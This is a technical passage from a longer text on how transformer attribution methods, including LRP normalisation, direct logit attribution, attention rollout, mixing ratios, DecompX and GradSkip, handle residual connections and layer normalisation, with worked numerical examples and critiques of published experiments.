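In the example, $U = 200$, $V = -198$ and $T = 2$. For $u$, the first fraction is 200/398 = 0.5025 and the second is 2/200 = 0.01, so each score of 100 becomes 0.5025. For $v$, the fractions are 198/398 = 0.4975 and 2/(−198) = −0.0101, so each score of −99 becomes 0.4975. The four normalised scores sum to 2. Chefer and colleagues prove that the normalisation conserves relevance and that each branch's total lies between zero and $T$. They apply the same formula to matrix products, where the raw scores do not conserve relevance.

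However, $v$ lowered each coordinate from 100 to 1, and its score is now positive and almost equal to that of $u$. Chefer and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, but it follows from their formula. Since $|U|/U$ is just the sign of $U$, the formula simplifies to

$$\bar R^u_i = \mathrm{sign}(U)\,\frac{T}{|U|+|V|}\,R^u_i$$

and likewise for $v$. For an addition, $U + V = T$. If $U$ and $V$ have the same sign, the factor is 1 and the scores do not change. If they have opposite signs, the formula shrinks both branches by the same factor and reverses the sign of the smaller one. So for skip connections the normalisation does nothing unless the branches disagree, and when they do, it presents the opposing branch as a supporting one.

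The formula also applies a single factor to all the tokens in a branch. Suppose the two coordinates belong to different tokens, with $u = (100, 2)$, $v = (-99, 1)$ and relevance $(1, 3)$. The raw scores are equal to $u$ and $v$, and the factor is 4/200 = 0.02. The normalised scores are $(2, 0.04)$ for $u$ and $(1.98, -0.02)$ for $v$. The total relevance is still 4, but the first token's share grows from 1 to 3.98 and the second's falls from 3 to 0.02, so nearly all of the relevance is assigned to the wrong token.

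Bounding each branch's total does not limit the individual scores either. With $u = (100, -99)$, $v = (-99, 100)$ and relevance $(1, 1)$, both branch totals are 1, so the factor is 1 and the scores of 100 and −99 remain.

It is unclear how much this harms the finished heatmaps. Chefer and colleagues build them by multiplying the relevance of the attention weights by the gradient and discarding negative products. Reversing the sign of an attention branch would swap the entries they keep with those they discard. They tested three reduced versions of their method, but all three keep the normalisation, so the experiments don't measure its effect.

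Another option is to ignore opposing branches. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to know what proportion of each translated word came from the source sentence and what proportion from the words already generated. Proportions cannot be negative, so they used the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, including at the residual connections. In the example, this rule gives all the relevance to $u$ and none to $v$. They also tried $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ but rejected it because the heatmaps did not look reasonable.

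| Rule | Score per coordinate of $u$ | Score per coordinate of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | −99 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | 50 | −49.5 |
| Normalisation of Chefer and colleagues | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the basic and epsilon rules show that $v$ opposed the output. The normalisation used by Chefer et al. is very close to the setting that Voita et al. rejected.

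### Multiplying by a gradient instead of dividing

Computing scores as activation times modified gradient avoids the division, as it does for linear layers. The derivative of $u + v$ with respect to either branch is 1, so both branches receive the same gradient $g$ from above, and their scores are $u_i g_i$ and $v_i g_i$.

These scores equal those of the basic rule but are more stable numerically. Let $u = 100$ and $g = 1$, and let $v$ move from −99.5 to −100.5. The basic rule fails when the sum passes through zero, but these scores change smoothly from 100 and −99.5 to 100 and −100.5. Adding a stabiliser to the basic rule does not solve the problem, because it distorts the scores when the sum is small. If the sum and $\epsilon$ are both 0.001, the epsilon rule gives $u$ a score of 50 instead of 100.

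Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use this form for language models. They start from a chosen token's unembedding vector, whose inner product with the final residual stream gives the token's score, and pass it backward through the network. At every skip connection, they add the vector that comes back through the block to the one that bypasses it. The score of an input embedding is its inner product with the vector that reaches the input.

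Inner products have another advantage over rules that work on each coordinate separately. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, point out that in a transformer without normalisation, one can multiply the residual stream by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to keep the network's function unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, so a good score should not depend on them.

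For example, let $u = (3, 1)$, $v = (-1, 1)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. The relevance is $(2, 2)$, and the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives $u$ a total of 3 and $v$ a total of 1. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same rule gives 4 and 0. The inner products $u \cdot g$ and $v \cdot g$ are 4 and 0 in both coordinate systems.

None of this removes the cancellation. In the original example, the scores are still 100 and −99, and a heatmap built from them can still be noisy.

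### The residual stream as a sum

Because the residual stream is a running sum, its final value for a token is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward parts:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_l a_l + \sum_l m_l$$

Here $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of block $l$. A language model computes the logit, or score, of each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final stream with that token's unembedding vector $w$. Because an inner product distributes over a sum, the logit also splits into one term per component: $w \cdot x_0$, $w \cdot a_1$, $w \cdot m_1$ and so on.

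Reading off these terms is called direct logit attribution. Jantsch and colleagues trace it to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and to earlier work by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. Suppose the embedding is $(1, 2)$, an attention part adds $(3, 0)$, a feed-forward part adds $(-1, 1)$ and $w$ is $(2, 1)$. The contributions are 4, 6 and −1, which sum to the logit of 9. Real models normalise the final stream first, so the split is exact only if one holds the normalisation factor fixed. The outputs of individual heads and neurons are also added together, so the same calculation works for them.

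The method takes little compute and needs no rule for the skip connections, but it measures only direct contributions. Jantsch and colleagues note that it misses any effect a component has by changing the input of later layers, which makes it less informative for early layers. This limitation is even greater for input tokens. An earlier token's embedding is not part of the sum at the position where the model predicts the next token, so its direct contribution there is zero, and it can affect the prediction only through attention.

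### Counting paths

Indirect contributions travel along many paths. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with two additions each. At each of these 24 additions, a signal either goes through the component or bypasses it, so there are $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 paths from the bottom of the stream to the top. One path bypasses every component, and it is the only one that direct logit attribution for the embedding uses. Another 24 paths go through exactly one component, 276 go through two and 2,704,156 go through twelve. Counting the 12 heads in each attention part separately raises the number of paths to $26^{12}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$.

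A single backward pass adds up the contributions of all the paths by combining the two incoming gradients at every addition, so no method needs to list each path.

The contributions of individual paths are well defined only if each component is linear, for the same reason that one cannot apply GELU to each token's contribution separately. Splitting the output by path therefore requires replacing each component with a linear map, for instance by fixing the activation gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at their current values.

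Paths can cancel severely even when every component is linear and makes only a small change. If 24 linear components each subtract a tenth of the current stream, the stream ends at $0.9^{24}$, or about 0.08 of its starting value. A path through $k$ components contributes $(-0.1)^k$, and the absolute values of all the contributions add up to $1.1^{24}$, or about 9.85, roughly 123 times the net result. Direct logit attribution would assign the embedding a contribution of 1, more than twelve times its total effect.

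### Erasure and self-repair

Trained models also contain components that subtract what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues, working with very small transformers, describe the residual stream as a form of memory from which some components learn to delete information. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Dao and colleagues (2023) found attention heads in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model, that consistently remove the output of an earlier head. They showed that direct logit attribution can mislead because it does not account for this removal.

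Suppose component A adds 4 to a token's logit, and a later component B could behave in one of three ways. In the first case, B always writes −3.6. In the second, B erases 90% of what A writes. In the third, B is a backup that writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - A)$, which is zero when A writes 4.

| Behaviour of B | Direct score of A | Direct score of B | Activation × gradient for A | Leave-one-out score of A |
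|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes −3.6 | 4 | −3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Erases 90% of A | 4 | −3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Backup for A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Direct logit attribution gives identical scores in the first two rows, although A adds 4 to the logit in one case and only 0.4 in the other. Activation times gradient gives different scores because the gradient also passes through B.

The third row is a case of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often compensated. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained such backups. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token,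 which is another source of opposing branches.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution rather than one narrow task. They found self-repair throughout, but it was imperfect and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect.

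They identified two of the mechanisms. First, some neurons normally erase part of the head's output and stop doing so once the head is gone. In the second row of the table, removing A subtracts 4 from the logit, but B's output also rises from −3.6 to 0. The second mechanism is the final normalisation. If removing a head shrinks the stream's standard deviation from 10 to 8, the model divides by 8 instead of 10, and every remaining contribution grows by 25%.

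Leave-one-out scores therefore understate the contribution of components that have a backup, just as they understate that of redundant inputs. In the third row, A produced the whole logit of 4 in the intact model, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1. A method that correctly attributes 4 to A can look inaccurate when researchers test it against the leave-one-out score of 1.

Activation patching overwrites a component's output and reruns the rest of the model, so it captures both direct and indirect effects, but it needs a separate run for each component. Jantsch and colleagues designed their method to recover the indirect effects in one backward pass. Their method can account for erasure, but not for a backup like the one in the third row, because the backup is inactive in the intact model, where its gate is zero.

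### Rewriting a block without its skip connection

If a feed-forward part without a skip connection could compute the same function as $x + \mathrm{FFN}(x)$, rewriting the network this way would avoid the problem, because there would be no separate branches to compare. Mijoski and Karbevski asked when this is possible with the same number of hidden neurons, for feed-forward parts without biases or normalisation.

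The gated layers in most current language models, such as SwiGLU, can never reproduce the effect of a skip connection. Each neuron multiplies two quantities that are both zero at $x = 0$, so near zero the layer's output shrinks with the square of $x$, while the skip connection contributes $x$ itself, which shrinks only linearly. The same is true of stacks of any depth, because a stack's derivative at zero is the identity matrix with skip connections and zero without them.

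Plain ReLU and GELU layers can absorb a skip connection in rare cases. Both functions satisfy $g(-z) = g(z) - z$, so reversing the sign of a neuron's input weights adds a linear term to the output. For example, $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$. In general, reversing a set $S$ of neurons must produce exactly the missing $x$, which requires

$$W_2[:,S]\;W_1[S,:] = -I$$

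where $I$ is the $d \times d$ identity matrix and $S$ contains at least $d$ neurons. Mijoski and Karbevski prove that, apart from degenerate weights, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It amounts to $d^2$ equations, or 589,824 for the 768-dimensional stream of GPT-2 small, and weights drawn at random satisfy them with probability zero.

The reverse is just as rare, so a typical layer without a skip connection has no equivalent layer of the same width that has one. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, had already shown this for ReLU. They conclude that skip connections change which functions a layer can represent without making it more expressive.

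Extra neurons solve the problem for ReLU and GELU. Since $g(z) - g(-z) = z$, pairs of neurons with opposite pre-activations can carry the input through unchanged. This almost always takes exactly $d$ extra neurons, so a layer with the usual $4d$ would have to grow by a quarter.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how much their branches cancel. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) uses the identity $|x| = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ to show that a ReLU block with a skip connection can fold a line in two. At $x = -1$, the skip connection contributes −1 and the ReLU branch contributes 2, so they partly cancel. Without a skip connection, the same function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose terms at that point are 0 and 1 and don't cancel. The size of the opposing scores therefore depends partly on how one writes the network, which violates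 implementation invariance for internal components.

Skip connections make a larger difference in very narrow networks. *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks* (2026) describes a function from an interval to the plane that no plain network of width two can approximate, however deep. A residual network with a two-dimensional stream and one hidden neuron per block computes it exactly. Transformers are much wider than these networks, and Mijoski and Karbevski note that plain networks with more than $d$ neurons per layer can approximate any continuous function if they are deep enough.

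Approximate rewriting is therefore a separate question from exact rewriting. Karbevski and Mijoski tested how well a GELU layer can compensate for a mismatched linear term. They used random weights to build targets that were each the sum of a GELU layer and a linear map, then trained a layer of the same shape with a skip connection to reproduce them. The relative error was 4% to 6%, compared with 11% to 14% for the best purely linear fit. Results on random targets are weak evidence about trained models, and an explanation of an approximate copy could differ from an explanation of the original.

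Training a model without skip connections from the start is possible but difficult. Karbevski and Mijoski cite work in which such transformers needed about five times as many training steps, even with a modified attention mechanism. Mijoski and Karbevski describe later experiments with vision transformers in which a careful initialisation made training stable. But training from the start produces a new model, which will generally compute a different function from the model that needed explaining.

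The standard transformer block normalises the input $x$ of its feed-forward part to $N(x)$. No feed-forward part that receives only $N(x)$ can exactly reproduce the sum $x + \mathrm{FFN}(N(x))$, whatever its width, activation function or biases. This is because $N(x)$ is never longer than $\sqrt{d}$, so the output of any such feed-forward part stays within a fixed bound, while the sum grows without limit as $x$ grows.

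## Estimating how much passes through the skip connection

Many explanations of transformers are token-to-token maps. For each block, a matrix records how much of each token's new vector came from each token in the layer below, and multiplying the matrices traces the last layer back to the input. Attention weights, the obvious entries, leave out the skip connection, which carries each token's own vector forward. The skip connection's share belongs on the diagonal, and most of these methods have to set its size.

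### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, gave the skip connection half. Their method, attention rollout, averages the attention weights $A$ of each block over its heads, adds the identity matrix $I$, and divides by two so that each row sums to one again. It then multiplies the results for all $L$ blocks:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I,\qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

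Each entry of the product is a sum over paths between two tokens, and the weight of a path is the product of its steps. Suppose a model has two blocks, and in both of them token 1 attends to itself with weight 0.2 and to token 2 with weight 0.8, while token 2 attends only to itself. The first row of $\hat A$ is then (0.6, 0.4), and the first row of the product is (0.36, 0.64). Multiplying the raw attention matrices would instead give a first row of (0.04, 0.96).

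The half comes from rescaling the matrix, not from estimating how much passes through the skip connection. Abnar and Zuidema start from $V_{l+1} = V_l + AV_l = (A + I)V_l$, where $V_l$ holds the token vectors of layer $l$, and divide $A + I$ by two so that each row again sums to one. The equation treats the output of attention as an average of the token vectors, but a real block first multiplies them by learned matrices, which can shrink, enlarge or rotate them. Rollout also leaves out normalisation, the feed-forward part and any difference in importance between heads.

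The equal split has a large effect over many blocks. In a 12-block model, the path that uses only skip connections carries $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.0002, of the total. If attention supplied only 20% of each block's output, that path would carry $0.8^{12}$, or about 0.07, roughly 280 times as much. With 100 tokens and uniform attention, rollout attributes 1.02% of a token's final vector to the token itself, barely more than the 1% it attributes to each other token. With 20% from attention, the token's own share would be 7.8%.

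Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared each token's score with a leave-one-out score, computed by replacing the token with an unknown-word marker. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. They also tested attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow to each input token, and its correlation was 0.70. Both methods had a much smaller advantage over raw attention on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

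None of these experiments varied the half. One result does suggest that it can do harm. In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity, yet the correlation with the leave-one-out scores was 0.32 for rollout and 0.69 for raw attention. Halving the other entries does not change their order, so the drop must come from the classification token, whose own entry rises to at least one half. (This extra token's final vector is the input to the classifier.)

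### Measuring each branch by its length

The output of an attention head at token $i$ is a sum of vectors $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $f$ applies the head's value and output matrices. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of by the weight alone.

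The difference matters because a large weight can multiply a short vector. In BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, the marker that separates two passages of text receives a lot of attention, but its vectors contribute little. The rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

That analysis covered attention alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the skip connection and the normalisation that follows it in BERT. With the normalisation's standard deviation fixed at its computed value, the output of the attention block is exactly a sum of one vector per input token, plus a bias. Let $c_i$ be the part of token $i$'s output that comes from other tokens, and $p_i$ the part that comes from token $i$ itself.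 The mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

For example, let the skip vector be (4, 0), and let attention add (1, 0) from the token itself and (0, 1) from other tokens. Ignoring normalisation, $p = (5, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, so the mixing ratio is 1/6, or about 17%. If the attention weights were 0.2 and 0.8, as in the earlier example, rollout would give a ratio of 40%.

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the average ratio in several ways on 992 Wikipedia passages:

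| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights with rollout's equal split | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Vector lengths, attention and skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, attention, skip connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By this measure, rollout overstates the mixing in BERT-base by a factor of about 2.6 and in RoBERTa-base by a factor of about 3. Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why attention adds so little. The value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors, to an estimated 88% of their length in BERT-base and 80% in BERT-large, and attention puts large weights on short vectors. In BERT-tiny, the value and output matrices lengthen vectors to an estimated 186% of their length, and the mixing ratio is 37%, compared with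 15% in BERT-large.

The ratio varies widely between tokens. In BERT-base, individual ratios ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, and they were higher in early layers than in late ones. In the middle and late layers, masked tokens, which the model had to predict, had ratios of 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall. This makes sense because a masked token carries little information of its own, so its representation has to come more from context.

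The remaining 81.2% in BERT-base is closer to the share that stays at the token's own position than to the skip connection's share alone, because $p_i$ also includes what attention reads from the token itself. Over 12 layers, this share compounds to about 0.08 ($0.812^{12}$), compared with about 0.0003 ($0.514^{12}$) for rollout. Both figures are rough because they multiply averages, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain.

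A more serious limitation is that lengths have no sign. In the cancellation example from the previous section, the skip vector is (100, 100) and attention adds (−99, −99). Attention receives 49.75% of the total length, and Chefer and colleagues' normalisation gives it the same share. If the attention vector comes from other tokens, this share is the mixing ratio, but a block whose branches are nearly equal and reinforce each other could have the same ratio.

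In 2024, Kobayashi and colleagues applied the approach to the second skip connection, which goes around the feed-forward network. In most layers of BERT-base and GPT-2, the vectors on this connection were more than twice as long as the network's output. Skip vectors this long limit how much the network can change the balance among the tokens already mixed into a vector. The skip vector was less dominant in BERT's tenth and eleventh layers and in GPT-2's early layers.

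Lengths can also depend heavily on a few coordinates. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated their measurement of how much the feed-forward network changes token contributions without the 1% of coordinates that the following normalisation scales down most. The average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

### Multiplying matrices or carrying vectors forward

GlobEnc, a 2022 method by Modarressi and colleagues, replaces rollout's equal split with measured vector lengths. In each layer, it splits every output vector into one part per input token and adds the skip vector to the token's own part. It carries these parts through both normalisations and the second skip connection but leaves out the feed-forward network. It then rescales the parts' lengths to sum to one, puts them in a matrix for the layer, and multiplies the layers' matrices to get the final map.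 It doesn't need a separate identity matrix because the diagonal of each matrix already includes the skip connection.

ALTI, introduced by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), has a similar structure. It treats the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation as constants, which makes the attention block linear, and splits the block's output into one vector per input token. It scores each vector by how close it is to the output vector rather than by its length. For example, if one token contributes (5, 0) and another (−1, 0), the output is (4, 0). Scoring by length would give the second token a sixth of the credit, although it opposes the result. Scoring by distance treats it as a poor match because it is far from the output. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of scores across layers, as rollout does.

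According to Arras and colleagues, the later ALTI-Logit method uses this product for only part of the calculation. It starts with direct logit attribution, then divides each layer's attention contribution among the layer's input vectors and uses the ALTI matrices to trace these shares back to the input tokens.

Multiplying matrices discards information because each entry is a single number. Suppose token 1 starts as (2, 0) and the first attention block adds (0, 1) from token 2, making token 1's vector (2, 1). In the second block, token 1 attends only to itself, and the head adds (0, −1), which leaves (2, 0) and removes everything that came from token 2. If we measure contributions by vector length, token 1's shares in the first block are 2/3 from itself and 1/3 from token 2, and in the second block it draws entirely on its own position. The product of the matrices therefore attributes a third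 of token 1's final vector to token 2.

DecompX avoids this by keeping the vectors. At every position $i$, it stores one vector $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ for each input token $k$, and these vectors sum to the position's full vector, apart from biases. An attention block without normalisation updates them like this:

$$x'_{i\leftarrow k} = x_{i\leftarrow k} + \sum_{h}\sum_j \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_{j\leftarrow k})$$

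Here $h$ runs over the heads, $f^h$ is linear because we omit its bias, and the attention weights are fixed at their computed values. The first term is the skip connection, which needs no coefficient because it only adds vectors that come from the same input token. In the example, token 2's part is (0, 1) after the first block and (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (0, 0) after the second.

The method divides every part by the same computed standard deviation at a normalisation, and multiplies every part by the same secant slope at a GELU. The classifier's weights then turn each part into a signed contribution to the output score, so the method doesn't need the parts' lengths. But it uses much more memory than a token-to-token matrix. For 128 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors, each layer needs about 12.6 million numbers instead of 16,384.

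With all these factors fixed, the network is linear, apart from biases. A backward pass through it, multiplied by the input embeddings, therefore gives the same token scores as carrying the vectors forward. So a method that propagates signed contributions exactly doesn't need to estimate the skip connection's share, whether it works forward or backward. A method needs this estimate only if it reduces each block to a matrix of non-negative numbers.

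### Do contributions within a layer combine?

Chaining also assumes that contributions measured for separate parts combine into the contributions for the whole. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tested this assumption inside single layers of BERT-base on 1,700 sentences. Its method, layer-wise integrated gradients, applies integrated gradients to the distance between a token's output vector and the output it would have at the baseline.

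Suzuki and colleagues calculated token contributions in two ways. The first treated the layer as a single function. The second measured how much each token contributed to each attention head and how much each head contributed to the layer's output, multiplied the two, and summed over the heads. Each list of contributions sums to one, and the distance between the two lists would be zero if they were identical.

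The smallest distance was 0.77 when the whole-layer calculation used a baseline of zero vectors, and 0.21 when every token started as a copy of the target token, whose output the calculation explains.

The skip connection plausibly explains this difference. In the step from the heads to the output, Suzuki and colleagues hold the skip vector fixed, so all the credit passes through attention, but the whole-layer calculation from zero credits the skip vector. When the baseline consists of copies of the target token, the skip vector has the same value at both ends of the path, so it contributes nothing to either calculation. The distance rose again, to 0.78, when Suzuki and colleagues added an estimate of the target token's own contribution back into the whole-layer list.

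This explanation could also account for the size of the gap. If the skip connection supplied 80% of the credit in one list and none in the other, and attention were spread over many tokens, the distance would be about 0.8. But Suzuki and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they warn against comparing distances across whole-layer baselines because the baseline also changes the scale.

### Weighting attention by gradients

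Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI produce the same map no matter which class one wants to explain. Chefer and colleagues criticize rollout for this and for not separating contributions that raise the score from those that lower it. Their own method makes each block's matrix depend on the class.

For every head, they compute two quantities for the attention weights: the relevance $R_A$, using their LRP rules, and the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score. They multiply the two entry by entry ($\odot$), replace negative products with zero, average over the heads ($\mathbb{E}_h$) and add the identity. With the blocks numbered from the input,

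$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R_A^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right],\qquad C = \bar A^{(B)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

The explanation is the row of $C$ that belongs to the classification token.

Later in 2021, the same authors published a simpler method that drops LRP and replaces $R_A$ with the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot A^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right]$$

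The product $\nabla A \odot A$ is Gradient × Input applied to the attention weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar et al., 2026) groups the two methods together and lists residual paths among the factors that still complicate attribution for transformers.

In both formulas, the skip connection has a weight of one, while the size of the attention term depends on the gradients. The balance between the branches therefore depends on the scale of the output score. For example, in the simpler method, suppose token a affects the output through a single attention weight and contributes $y$ to the score. Gradient × Input gives that weight a value of $y$, so token a scores $y$. Suppose token b also contributes $y$, but through two attention weights in successive blocks. Each weight has a value of $y$, because the gradient already includes the effect of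 everything that happens later. The chain multiplies the two values, so token b scores $y^2$.

If both tokens contribute 0.5, their scores are 0.5 and 0.25. If both contribute 2, their scores are 2 and 4. The ranking reverses even though the tokens are equally important in both cases. Rollout avoids this problem because its entries are proportions that sum to one in each row.

Discarding the negative products makes every matrix in the chain non-negative, so the final map is also non-negative and cannot show evidence against the chosen class. If the word "not" lowers a review's positive score, it may receive the same score of zero as a word with no effect. A user can't learn from such a map why the model was unsure, or which part of an image nearly changed its answer. Computing a second map for another class helps somewhat, particularly when there are only two classes. With many classes, a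 patch can count against "cat" without supporting any particular alternative.

Keeping the signs would not be enough on its own, because multiplying two negative entries from successive blocks gives a positive number, and the token would appear to support the class. For token b, a contribution of −0.5 in each of two blocks would become +0.25. A signed map must combine blocks differently, for example by adding vectors, as DecompX does.

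### Estimating a skip coefficient for each layer

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, estimate the skip connection's share from the data. In their method, GradSkip, $O^l$ is the matrix of patch vectors that layer $l$ outputs, and $G^l$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to it. The share of the main path, and the share left for the skip connection, are

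$$\beta^l_{\text{main}} = \frac{\sum_{i,k}|G^l_{ik}\,O^l_{ik}|}{\sum_{i,k}\left(|G^l_{ik}\,O^l_{ik}| + |G^l_{ik}\,O^{l-1}_{ik}|\right)},\qquad \beta^l_{\text{skip}} = 1-\beta^l_{\text{main}}$$

where $i$ runs over patches and $k$ over coordinates. The method then passes relevance down one layer:

$$R^{l-1} = \beta^l_{\text{main}}\,(W^l)^\top R^l + \beta^l_{\text{skip}}\,R^l$$

GradSkip builds the matrix $W^l$ by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the attended patch's vector, then rescaling each row to sum to one. It also weights the heads instead of simply averaging them. Half of a head's weight depends on how much gradient reaches the patches it attends to, with a weight of zero for heads below a quarter of the layer's maximum. The other half depends on the Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the head's attention is.

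If $O^l$ is the full output of the block, as Buratti and colleagues define it, then a block that changes nothing has $O^l = O^{l-1}$. The two sums are then equal and $\beta_{\text{main}}$ is 0.5, the same as in rollout. This contradicts their statement that a block that acts mainly as an identity contributes little through its main path.

The formula misstates the branch's share because the full output $O^l$ already contains the skip vector $O^{l-1}$. For a single coordinate with a gradient of 1, a skip value of 0.8 and a branch that adds 0.2, the output is 1, so $\beta_{\text{main}} = 1/1.8$, or 56%, although the branch supplied only 20% of the output. If the skip value is 100 and the branch subtracts 99, $\beta_{\text{main}} = 1/101$, or about 1%, although the branch cancelled almost all of the skip value. Replacing $O^l$ with the branch's own output, $O^l - O^{l-1}$, would give 20% and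 49.7%. Like the vector lengths, these shares would still not show that the branch subtracts from the skip value in the second case.

There is also only one coefficient per layer, which cannot represent differences between tokens. Buratti and colleagues motivate their method by noting that a block can leave some tokens almost unchanged while transforming others strongly, and the wide range of mixing ratios in BERT supports this. Because all the quantities in GradSkip are non-negative, its maps also cannot show counter-evidence.

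GradSkip nevertheless scored well in the paper's experiments. The researchers measured the class score on 5,000 ImageNet images as they inserted or deleted the most relevant pixels first. A higher insertion–deletion score is better. They also ran a violation test, which counts how often a feature's relevance contradicts its effect, and the pointing game, which checks whether the most relevant point lies on the object. The table gives results for ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. MUTEX, the strongest competitor, builds its maps by masking parts of the image.

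| Method | Insertion–deletion | Violations | Pointing game | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.484 | 67 |

The results in the first two columns come from filling removed pixels with the average colour. With random values instead, GradSkip's insertion–deletion lead over MUTEX was larger (0.45 against 0.40), but a method called Finer-CAM had slightly fewer violations. On a second model, DeiT-Base, MUTEX scored higher in the pointing game (0.837 against 0.831). GradSkip's clearest lead was in segmentation, where its maps had an overlap of 0.371 with the labelled regions, compared with 0.241 for MUTEX.

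GradSkip achieves this while ignoring the classification token, which a standard vision transformer uses to compute its prediction. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this token may discard useful information. The segmentation model, SegFormer, has no classification token.

These results don't show that the skip coefficient helps, because the ablations cover only the weighting of heads. Removing any one part of this weighting puts GradSkip behind MUTEX: the insertion–deletion score falls from 0.45 to 0.37 without the gradient threshold, to 0.35 without the Gini coefficient and to 0.33 without the gradient term. These settings were also tuned on the ImageNet validation set, from which the test images were drawn. Isolating the effect of the skip coefficient would take one more run, with $\beta_{\text{main}}$ fixed at 0.5 in every layer and the rest of the method unchanged.

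## Layer normalisation on the residual path

The residual stream is a sum, but layer normalisation divides it by its standard deviation, $\sigma(x)$, before each block receives it. Researchers can merge the other normalisation steps, centring and the learned scale and shift, into the neighbouring weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that multiplication by $1/\sigma(x)$ is then the only input-dependent step between the stream and a block's input.

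Dividing by this one number couples everything written to the stream. If two components write $a$ and $b$, the next block receives $(a+b)/\sigma(a+b)$, so changing $b$ also changes how much $a$ contributes. This coupling also causes the loss of relevance expected for Gradient × Input from the homogeneity test.

### Deriving the collapse

Let $\tilde x$ be the centred vector and $s = \sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$, so that the output is $y_j = \tilde x_j/s$. Centring is linear and conserves relevance, which leaves the division. Increasing $\tilde x_i$ changes $y_i$ directly, but it also changes $s$ and hence every other output:

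$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{s} - \frac{\tilde x_i\,\tilde x_j}{d\,s^3}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Now multiply by $\tilde x_i$ and sum over $i$. Since $\sum_i \tilde x_i^2 = d\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$,

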